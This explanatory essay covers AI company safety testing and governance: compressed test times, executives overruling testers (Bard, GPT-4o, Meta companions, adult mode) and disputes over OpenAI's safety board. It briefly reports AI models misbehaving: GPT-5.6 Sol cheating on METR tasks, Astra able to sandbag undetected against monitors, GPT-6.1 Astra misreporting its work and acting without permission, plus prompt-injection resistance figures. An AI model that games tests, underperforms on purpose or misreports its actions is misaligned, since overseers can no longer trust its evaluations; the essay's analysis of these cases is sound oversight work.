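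The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models for misuse, but had done so only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints and then releasing a later version.

OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no common standard required fine-tuning tests and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

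### When automation can replace time

Automation can shorten testing without making it less thorough when staff know which failure they are looking for, a program can recognise it and many trials can run side by side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that staff ran the model through more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks drawn from work inside the company. Human testers could not run that many in six months. If the tasks were independent, they gave a 95% chance of seeing any given behaviour that occurs once in 18,000 tasks, provided the monitor recognised it.

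OpenAI also used AI attackers to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Half the prompts in its fixed tests came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, so the model couldn't pass just by resisting familiar attacks. A separate test covered instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these, up from 96.23%. At the remaining 0.21% success rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would still succeed at least once about 19% of the time. Measuring a rate that small takes a very large number of trials, so automation is better here than extra weeks of manual testing.

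Automated testing helps much less with a failure that nobody has thought to define, such as the flattery in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the update passed the automated checks, although some human testers had found the model slightly "off".

A capable model can also make test results unreliable by cheating. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate how long a software task it can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures robust. Running the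 same tasks again on more computers would not have helped much, because people first had to decide how to interpret the attempts.

Deliberate underperformance is worse still, because it makes a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra that the model could underperform deliberately without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors. If a model hides a capability in every trial, running 3,000 trials instead of 300 won't reveal it.

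Automated scores need checking, too. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September. Nineteen days later, it corrected the card's results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because the test had been set up wrongly. The same kind of mistake in a test for catastrophic risk could lead a company to release a model it should have held back.

OpenAI's 2025 answer is therefore reasonable for question sets and known attacks. It doesn't address the complaint about specially trained versions, because a faster test of the ordinary model can't replace a test that nobody ran on those versions.

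### Testing time in 2026

Outside evaluators provide the best recent evidence on testing time, because some of them publish how long they had. METR had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release, and said it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. Three weeks later, it again had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5, and ran five tasks. METR did not say how long it had access to Claude Mythos 5 in June, but described a minimal set of tasks meant to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, which the tasks proved too easy to do. METR said a more confident assessment would need not only more time but also more evaluations and more information from Anthropic.

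Other testers had less time, and some had days where they once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often shared one connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap prevented large tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies grant this access voluntarily, so evaluators have to "stay on their good side". If he is right, evaluators probably complain less in public than in private.

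In December, Apollo Research said that OpenAI had narrowed the scope of a four-month study of its models and safeguards, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported. Researchers warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Four months is long by 2026 standards, but extra time helps an evaluator little if it can't examine the relevant systems.

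Governments can also cut testing short. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, but reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

None of these figures measures how long the companies' own staff test a model. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra gives no testing times. But the public information about Astra doesn't fit the trend, because OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its safeguards. The delay came after OpenAI's own models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the delay a day after a US senator wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security practices.

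### Normalisation of deviance

When testing times shrink without an obvious disaster, many people think of the space shuttle. In January 1986, rubber seals in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed in cold weather, and the crew of seven died. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA had launched, and in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she traced how engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights. They treated it as a problem at first, because the design did not allow for any damage. But the shuttles kept coming home, the engineers found technical reasons to tolerate the damage, and similar damage on later flights came to seem normal.

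Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. A group departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard, from which the group later departs again. She argued that managers mostly followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable, and rejected the popular view that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

The 24 shuttle missions before Challenger's last flight all returned safely, but that record should have given little reassurance. At the same 95% standard, 24 successes can't rule out a roughly 12% chance of disaster on each flight. Likewise, an AI company that has released ten models after hurried tests, with no serious harm, can't rule out from that record alone a 25% chance of serious harm from the next one.

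Showing that an AI company has gone through the same process would require evidence that staff first saw a short test as a departure from their standard, and later accepted another because the first had ended well. The GPT-4o case provides evidence for the first part. OpenAI's representative said in 2024 that squeezing the tests into a week was not the best way to test a model, so he, at least, did not yet see it as normal.

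Later events fit the theory. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 while a team was still refining the model's responses, work that it normally finished before a launch, according to Kahn and colleagues. Two members of the board's safety committee replied that the release demonstrated rigorous evaluation. By April 2025 testers were saying that testing usually lasted days, and Heidecke was calling the pace a good balance. OpenAI had also cited GPT-4o's safe use as a reason for confidence, but to defend the model's risk rating, not the length of the tests. No manager in these accounts justifies a short test by pointing to the harmless outcome of the last one.

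Competition or better automation could also have produced the same sequence. If fear of rivals shortened the tests, they should lengthen once the rivals also slow down, but they will stay short if staff have come to regard a few days as normal. The leading companies began calling for a slower pace only in September 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the tests will lengthen.

Astra's delay shows that OpenAI could still stop for a danger it recognised. But the delay came after an accident, so it is weaker evidence against normalisation than it looks. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger, and still lost Columbia in 2003 after years of tolerating foam that broke off the fuel tank and struck the spacecraft. So far, the AI record is consistent with Vaughan's theory but does not prove it.

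A legal minimum would prevent this kind of drift whatever its cause, because a company couldn't shorten the testing period after a launch that went well. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes a minimum that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because some faults in more capable models are hard to bring out in a short test. A company would have to wait that long before using a model internally for anything except safety testing. The period would start when the developer files a digital fingerprint of that exact version with an auditor, so a later checkpoint would need a separate waiting period. The law would also have to cover testers' access and effort. Otherwise, a company could wait the full ten days while its testers shared one capped connection and made 300 attempts instead of 3,000.

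## Releasing a product after staff have objected

Extra testing time helps only if the person who decides on the launch acts on what the testers find. An executive has overruled a tester only if they knew of the finding or objection when they launched the product. To show that they knew, an outsider needs a message they answered, the minutes of a meeting they attended or their own admission, not just evidence that the concern was widely known inside the company.

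### When rejecting advice becomes a failure

Managers regularly reject advice, and often they should. Suppose a lab's testers object whenever they see a 10% chance of a serious defect. If their estimates are right, an executive who overrules ten such objections will on average have nine launches without a serious defect. The outcome of one launch is therefore weak evidence of whether the decision was sound, and how the executive reached it is better evidence.

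One sign of failure is that the executive gives no written reason for overruling the testers, who then don't know what evidence would have persuaded him.

Changing the testers' report does more damage. If a manager deletes their recommendation before the file reaches the executive, the executive may approve Heron without knowing that anyone wanted to stop it. The manager has then overruled the testers, and the executive's decision looks informed on paper when it wasn't.

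An executive can also answer an objection with irrelevant evidence. Customers who tried Heron may have given it a satisfaction score of 92%, but almost none of them asked about toxins, so the score would be about the same whether or not Heron helps poisoners. A tester's one worrying conversation is better evidence about the danger, even though the score seems more rigorous.

### Google's Bard

Google asked employees to try its chatbot Bard shortly before releasing it in March 2023. One called Bard "a pathological liar". Another found that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third thought its scuba-diving advice would probably injure or kill someone. In February, an employee had written in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note. Bloomberg gathered these details from internal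 documents and 18 current and former workers. Insurance Journal republished the investigation as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

Google was in a hurry because OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. In December, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed products against the company's AI principles, told her staff that some compromises might be necessary. Products still needed a perfect score on child safety, but 80 or 85% might be enough on fairness.

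In March, two of Gennai's reviewers submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the launch. Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks, according to two people who spoke to the New York Times for an article that Communications Today republished as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Bloomberg's sources said she had overruled the evaluation.

Gennai told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so reviewers were not supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks that the reviewers had left out. She told Bloomberg that she had then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google said it released Bard only as a limited experiment because of the internal debates. Some users got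 access on 21 March.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Gennai does not deny in either of her statements that she deleted the recommendation, and she would have had a reason to delete it if making one was outside the reviewers' role. The dispute about severity is harder to settle, because an outsider would need both versions of the document to tell whether the edits corrected the severity or understated it.

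It is also unclear who overruled whom. If the senior leaders saw only the edited version, they may not have known that their own reviewers wanted to stop the launch. They probably knew about the wider unease, because so many people had read the February note. They were also under pressure from above. In a recording that the Times reviewed, Gennai said that Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, had told research and safety executives that releasing AI was the company's priority, and had asked for their concerns with the words "Let's get in line."

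Calling the launch an "experiment" limited it, which gave the public some protection, but by Gennai's account it also meant that reviewers had no say in whether the launch went ahead. Employees told Bloomberg that leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of anything with that label.

Google had an argument for releasing Bard, since some employees thought its checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. A Google vice president, Elizabeth Reid, later testified in an antitrust case that the company had not rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft, a claim that Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts* ridiculed. Her testimony is some evidence for Google's side, but she was speaking about her own employer. Google's treatment of Meena, a similar chatbot, is evidence against her claim. Google announced Meena in 2020 and then held it back as too risky, according to three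 people who spoke to the Times. Bard may have been safer than Meena, but Google also faced a competitor by the time it released Bard.

Microsoft had a similar dispute over the chatbot in its Bing search engine, which it launched about six weeks before Bard. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. This is an explicit reason for not delaying, but a later fix doesn't help a user who has already followed bad advice about diving.

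### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year after its hurried launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI released an update that made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of how this happened, is unusually valuable evidence because the company admits that its decision to release the update was wrong.

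The problem began during reinforcement learning, a part of OpenAI's training in which a model writes answers, receives a score for each and learns to produce more of the kind that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

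The update then went through four kinds of checks. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, so they did little to check whether the model was too nice to ordinary ones. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Only the experienced staff who talk to each new model at length had misgivings, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

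OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over the testers' impressions. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later said that launching had been "the wrong call".

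*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation republished by Khaleej Times, gives more detail about the trial. Four employees said the winning version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off.

Users tend to like both better models and more flattering ones, so none of these numbers could distinguish the two. OpenAI had also trained the update to get thumbs-up ratings, so a trial that counted them partly measured whether the training had worked.

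An invented example shows how little such a trial can reveal. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 30% chance that an update is too flattering. Flattering updates win the user trial 90% of the time, and sound ones win it 80% of the time. If this update wins, the chance that it is flattering rises to about 33%, so the good result should make the manager slightly more worried. Suppose also that testers report an odd feeling about 60% of flattering updates and 20% of sound ones. If they also report one about this update, the chance rises to about 59%. The testers' vague impression is much stronger evidence than the trial result, even though they are often wrong.

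The decision was still harder than it looks in hindsight. The testers hadn't identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The newsletter Interconnects points out that odd models are common during development, that it is hard to tell what is wrong with them, and that relying on such judgments feels risky. It estimates that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release. If a company runs 200 independent checks and each gives a false alarm 1% of the time, a manager who stopped for every alarm would block 87% of launches of good models.

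OpenAI already knew that flattery was a risk. Staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not turned any of this work into a test that new versions had to pass. With such a test, a company doesn't have to rely on its testers to name the problem.

OpenAI promised to add a test for sycophancy. It also said it would block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It would let some users volunteer for an earlier trial phase, and would explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

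In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking for permission, although it was less lazy than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026). This is good evidence that deception could now stop a launch at OpenAI. However, the model had also failed its safety and alignment tests, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). Executives have yet to show publicly that they would stop a launch because of a tester's hunch when the test scores are good.

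### Meta's companion chatbots

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released AI companions in early 2024. These chatbots play a character and can act as a friend or romantic partner. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained internal messages about them through a lawsuit against Meta over children's safety on its platforms, and the messages became public in January 2026 as a result. Reuters described the messages in an article that LexisNexis republished as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*.

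Safety staff at Meta made at least two proposals and had more success with one than the other. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, the company's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it. A message from February suggests that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg agreed with them. An employee relayed that he wanted to stop adults from using underage characters for romance, and to stop the companions from having explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers.

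The other proposal was to give parents a way to turn the chatbots off. In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for such controls but that the AI group's leaders had refused, "stating Mark decision". The same exchange mentioned work on romantic chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also objected to the company's approach. He feared that sexual interactions would become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether Meta wanted its products to be known for that.

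A summary of a meeting on 20 February gives some idea of Zuckerberg's reasons. He wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed", to emphasise choice and non-censorship, and to let adults have racier conversations about sex. That position is coherent for adults, but it hardly explains a refusal of parental controls, which would have given parents more choice.

Meta accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents". Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that even this selection showed Zuckerberg giving instructions to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. The February message supports Stone. The filing also cites nothing that Zuckerberg wrote, so the claim that he rejected parental controls rests on an employee repeating what the AI group's leaders had said, and those leaders may have used his name to end an argument.

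Meta's chatbots didn't reliably follow the company's content rules. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that they included sexualised underage characters and would engage in sexual role-play with users of any age. In August, Reuters revealed that Meta's written guidelines allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the passage was a mistake and changed its policy. According to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, Damon McCoy, an expert witness for New Mexico, cited internal tests in which the chatbots broke Meta's content rules up to 67% of the time. That was the highest rate in the tests, but it means that a rule against explicit chats protected teenagers much less than a switch that turned the chatbots off.

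In January 2026, Meta removed teenagers' access to the companions until it could build a new version. Two months later, a jury in Santa Fe found the company liable for 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay $375 million (Fortune, 2026), the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation. The case covered the safety of Meta's platforms in general, including misleading statements and addictive design, so the verdict doesn't establish that Zuckerberg overruled his staff on chatbots.

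### OpenAI's planned adult mode

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' well-being, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI (OpenAI, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). Within hours, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults who had verified their age. He hadn't warned employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI presented the plan as part of a principle to "treat adult users like adults". When critics objected, Altman replied that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, 2025).

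OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would gain access to it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told them it would go ahead anyway. Its staff raised further concerns, including compulsive use, a shift towards more extreme content and the loss of real relationships.

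The most concrete evidence was about age checks. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour, and at one point its system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so about 12 million could have passed as adults, although not all of them would have sought out erotica. OpenAI answered that its system performed to industry standards and no such system would ever be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. That may be true, but even a 1% error rate would let a million minors through, and an industry standard doesn't help much in deciding whether that is acceptable.

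In early January, OpenAI also fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who led product policy and had opposed adult mode. The company accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). OpenAI maintained that this was why it fired her, Landymore reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. The timing raises suspicion, but it doesn't show which account is right, and other employees also opposed the product.

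OpenAI had meanwhile moved the planned launch from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again to concentrate on other products. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again* quoted the company's explanation that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later that month, OpenAI put the plan on hold indefinitely, saying it first wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT's limits on erotic content still applied.

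The objections probably contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop its plans for an adult chatbot, but other factors did too. Investors thought the product risked OpenAI's reputation for too little commercial gain. The company was also dropping side projects, and it closed its video app Sora in the same week. Its engineers had struggled to retrain models that had previously avoided erotica, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. In January, when the council's unanimous objection was the main new development, OpenAI had said it would continue.

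### The four cases side by side

| Case | Who objected | On what evidence | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, 2023 | Two official reviewers and many other employees | Dangerous and false answers in trial conversations; a formal risk evaluation | Senior leaders, after Gennai had edited the evaluation | Google launched Bard as a limited experiment |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Some expert testers | An impression that the model felt "slightly off" | OpenAI, which named no individual | OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days and changed its launch rules |
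| Meta's companions, 2024 | Child safety staff and the head of global policy | The foreseeable use of the chatbots for sexual role-play involving minors | Zuckerberg, according to employees' messages | Meta launched them, then removed teenagers' access in January 2026 |
| Adult mode, 2025–26 | The whole expert council, employees and investors | Past suicides, the risk of dependency and a 12% error rate in age checks | Altman announced it; OpenAI later shelved it | The feature has not launched |

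OpenAI corrected the flattering update in days, while Meta took about two years to remove teenagers' access to its companions, partly because the harm was easier for OpenAI to see. Flattery appeared in ordinary conversations worldwide, and OpenAI was watching users' reactions that weekend. A teenager who enjoys a romantic chat has no reason to report it, and parents who might have objected often wouldn't know about it. When users are unlikely to complain, a staff objection before launch may be the company's only early warning.

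Outsiders still know little about why the executives rejected these warnings. OpenAI explained its reasoning about GPT-4o only after the update had failed, and Gennai explained hers to reporters. The summary of Zuckerberg's February 2024 meeting appears to be the only record of an executive's reasons from the time of one of these decisions, and it became public because a state sued.

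## Skipping the company's own safety review

Bard's reviewers and the testers of the flattering GPT-4o update at least gave their opinions before launch, which reviewers can't do when a company skips the review. The best-known accusations of skipped reviews date from 2022 and 2023 and involve the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI shared with Microsoft. They contributed to Sam Altman's brief dismissal as chief executive in November 2023 and came up again in the spring of 2026 in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission.

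### What the safety board had to approve

Microsoft supplied the supercomputers on which OpenAI developed its models and also used the models in products such as Bing, so they could reach the public through either company. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) says that the companies established the safety board's procedures in 2021, expecting to need a comprehensive review before releases. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment", which usually means its use in another product. The reviewers' job included finding out what the model could do.

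In a statement for the same summit, OpenAI said the safety board approved decisions by either company to deploy a model above a certain threshold. The process strongly emphasized adversarial testing and also included alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. It did not cover earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model at all.

On paper, Microsoft needed the safety board's approval before giving Bing users a powerful new OpenAI model, and OpenAI needed it before selling one. There seems to be no public list of the safety board's members and no published penalty for ignoring it. A company that released a model without approval would have let down its business partner, but the partner often stood to gain from the release too. The people with clear power to punish a breach at OpenAI were its directors, who governed the non-profit that controlled the company and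 could dismiss its chief executive. The directors were separate from the safety board, although news reports often call both "the board".

### Three enhancements and one approval

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the then-unreleased GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy expert at Georgetown University, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. The story comes from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who drew on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises an excerpt from the book.

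This account comes from journalists' reporting rather than sworn evidence. The parts of Toner's 2026 testimony that journalists quoted are consistent with it but don't confirm it, because they concern Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight in general.

Even if Altman's statement was false, it may not have been a lie. He might have repeated what a colleague told him, or counted two approvals he expected as ones he already had. The safety board's messages to him from that winter would help show which of these happened.

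The story also doesn't establish that OpenAI released the other two enhancements without approval. If the company waited for the reviews, it didn't bypass them, and Altman's only fault was misinforming the directors. That would still have weakened the review, because directors who thought all three enhancements had been approved would have had no reason to ask about the two that hadn't.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

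In 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India as part of a new version of Bing, although the safety board had not approved it. Two members of the US Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, wrote in a letter to Altman that Microsoft first denied the test had taken place, then admitted it after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle. The admission is strong evidence that the test happened but weaker evidence that it lacked approval, because a company can admit to a test without admitting that the test needed a review.

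This is the clearest of the three cases of bypassing, because members of the public used the model before the reviewers had cleared it. But Microsoft ran the test, so Altman's responsibility depends on what he knew and when.

Accounts of Altman's role differ. According to the summary of Hagey's book, his fault was failing to tell the directors about the test. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting, that Altman had allowed Microsoft to run it. Windows Central, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a directors' meeting that Altman had attended.

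If Altman knew about the test during that meeting, he withheld information the directors needed. If he didn't, an ordinary employee had learned of a serious breach before the chief executive did, and OpenAI had a reporting failure. A dated message to Altman about the test would show which happened.

It is also unclear what OpenAI advised. By some accounts, it urged Microsoft not to launch the new Bing so early because the chatbot didn't seem ready. Microsoft went ahead in February 2023, and the chatbot soon threatened some users. That advice concerned the wider launch, so it doesn't show that OpenAI objected to the trial in India. But Microsoft's decision to launch anyway suggests that OpenAI's advice alone could not stop it, which is why the safety board's power of approval mattered.

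People also disagree about how dangerous the trial was. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that it posed little risk but set a bad precedent, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. thezvi considers it more serious, because records of the chatbot's strange behaviour entered the data companies use to train later models and could affect those models permanently. But the worldwide launch a few months later probably produced far more of these records. Campbell's view seems more accurate, and it gives a better reason to care about the review, because reviewers can't know that a release is low-risk until they have examined it.

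### The disputed legal exemption

The third episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI launched in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, described the episode in a video deposition that the jury saw on 6 May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

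Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel in 2021 and later became chief strategy officer. She testified that his account did not match Altman's.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, made the same accusation in a 52-page memo he wrote for OpenAI's independent directors in autumn 2023. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the DSB is the safety board). Sutskever testified about the memo in October 2025, and the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that he had little first-hand knowledge of the matter. Murati had given him all the screenshots in that section. He hadn't spoken to Kwon, and he didn't know whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

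The memo and Murati's testimony are therefore closer to one source than two, and Sutskever's belief that Altman had lied adds almost nothing to Murati's. The valuable part of the memo is the screenshots, which date from the time of the events.

Reports conflict on whether the safety board reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended Altman had released the model without a safety review. thezvi also wrote of a decision not to take it to the board. Sutskever testified that he didn't know. But according to Peters, Murati said she had made sure the model went through the board, to be safe.

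Murati's account is the best evidence because she was directly involved, spoke under oath, and had no obvious reason to protect Altman, whom she had just accused of lying. A lawyer's contention is not evidence. The safety board therefore probably did review GPT-4 Turbo.

Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and falsely told others that none was necessary. Schizer testified that directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. If Murati is right, the first assumption was false. Schizer's opinion of the false statement still holds, because a chief executive who invents a legal exemption damages the review process even when a colleague catches him.

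Altman allegedly claimed that the rule didn't apply to GPT-4 Turbo, which would have been an attempt at scoping out. There was a reasonable argument for leaving the model out, because it was a new version of one that OpenAI had already released. Even thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to lose his job, called the idea "not crazy". The accusation is that Altman attributed an opinion to the lawyers that they hadn't given, not that he wanted to release a dangerous model.

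Altman may have misunderstood the legal advice. Murati described the difference between Altman's and Kwon's statements as "misalignment", and someone in a hurry can easily repeat a lawyer's "probably not" as "no". When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon was still general counsel at the time, Sutskever couldn't remember. If Kwon had already changed jobs, someone else in the legal department could have given Altman the opinion. Murati's flat "No" counts against these explanations, but she could testify only to what the two men had told her.

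### How Altman and the companies replied

Altman testified on 12 May 2026. Under questioning by Molo, he rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The Daily Journal reported that when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie. These replies concern his character and do not establish what Kwon told him about GPT-4 Turbo.

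Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI argued Musk had sued mainly to undermine a competitor. Musk did own a rival AI company, and his motive is a good reason to distrust his lawyers' selection of evidence, but it gives little reason to distrust Murati, who wasn't a party to the case. Her own AI company also competes with OpenAI, but the screenshots she gave Sutskever date from before it existed. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for co-defendant Microsoft, attacked Schizer's evidence by stressing that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology. Schizer answered that he didn't need that knowledge to judge what a board's responsibilities are.

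The trial was mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and a verdict on that question could not settle whether Altman had misled Murati about a safety review. Musk had also asked the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their posts, but both were still leading the company in November 2026.

### How much the reviews mattered in Altman's dismissal

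On 16 November 2023, four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. They were Toner, Sutskever, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Their public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board".

Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern in Altman's behaviour, involving his honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The test in India was one of the warning signs, according to TechCrunch, but many others had nothing to do with safety reviews. Altman had not told the directors that he personally owned OpenAI's $175 million investment fund. They also hadn't known in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Former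 OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes Toner as saying in an interview, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter."

Toner also accused Altman of lying to other directors to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that praised Anthropic's approach to safety. In Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, which McCauley had never said. thezvi considers this the most serious accusation and sufficient reason to dismiss Altman.

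Sutskever's evidence also suggests that the safety reviews did not start the conflict with Altman. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before the dismissal, since before the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, and had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Murati, the source of the accusation about GPT-4 Turbo, called her own criticism "completely management related".

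The three episodes therefore probably mattered less for the danger of any particular model than for what they suggested about Altman's reliability. Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened the directors. After the law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal, OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the cause had been a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety. The two are connected, however, because directors who don't run the tests themselves depend on what executives tell them. A chief executive they can't believe is a safety problem even if every model so far has been harmless.

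### Why staff and Microsoft brought him back

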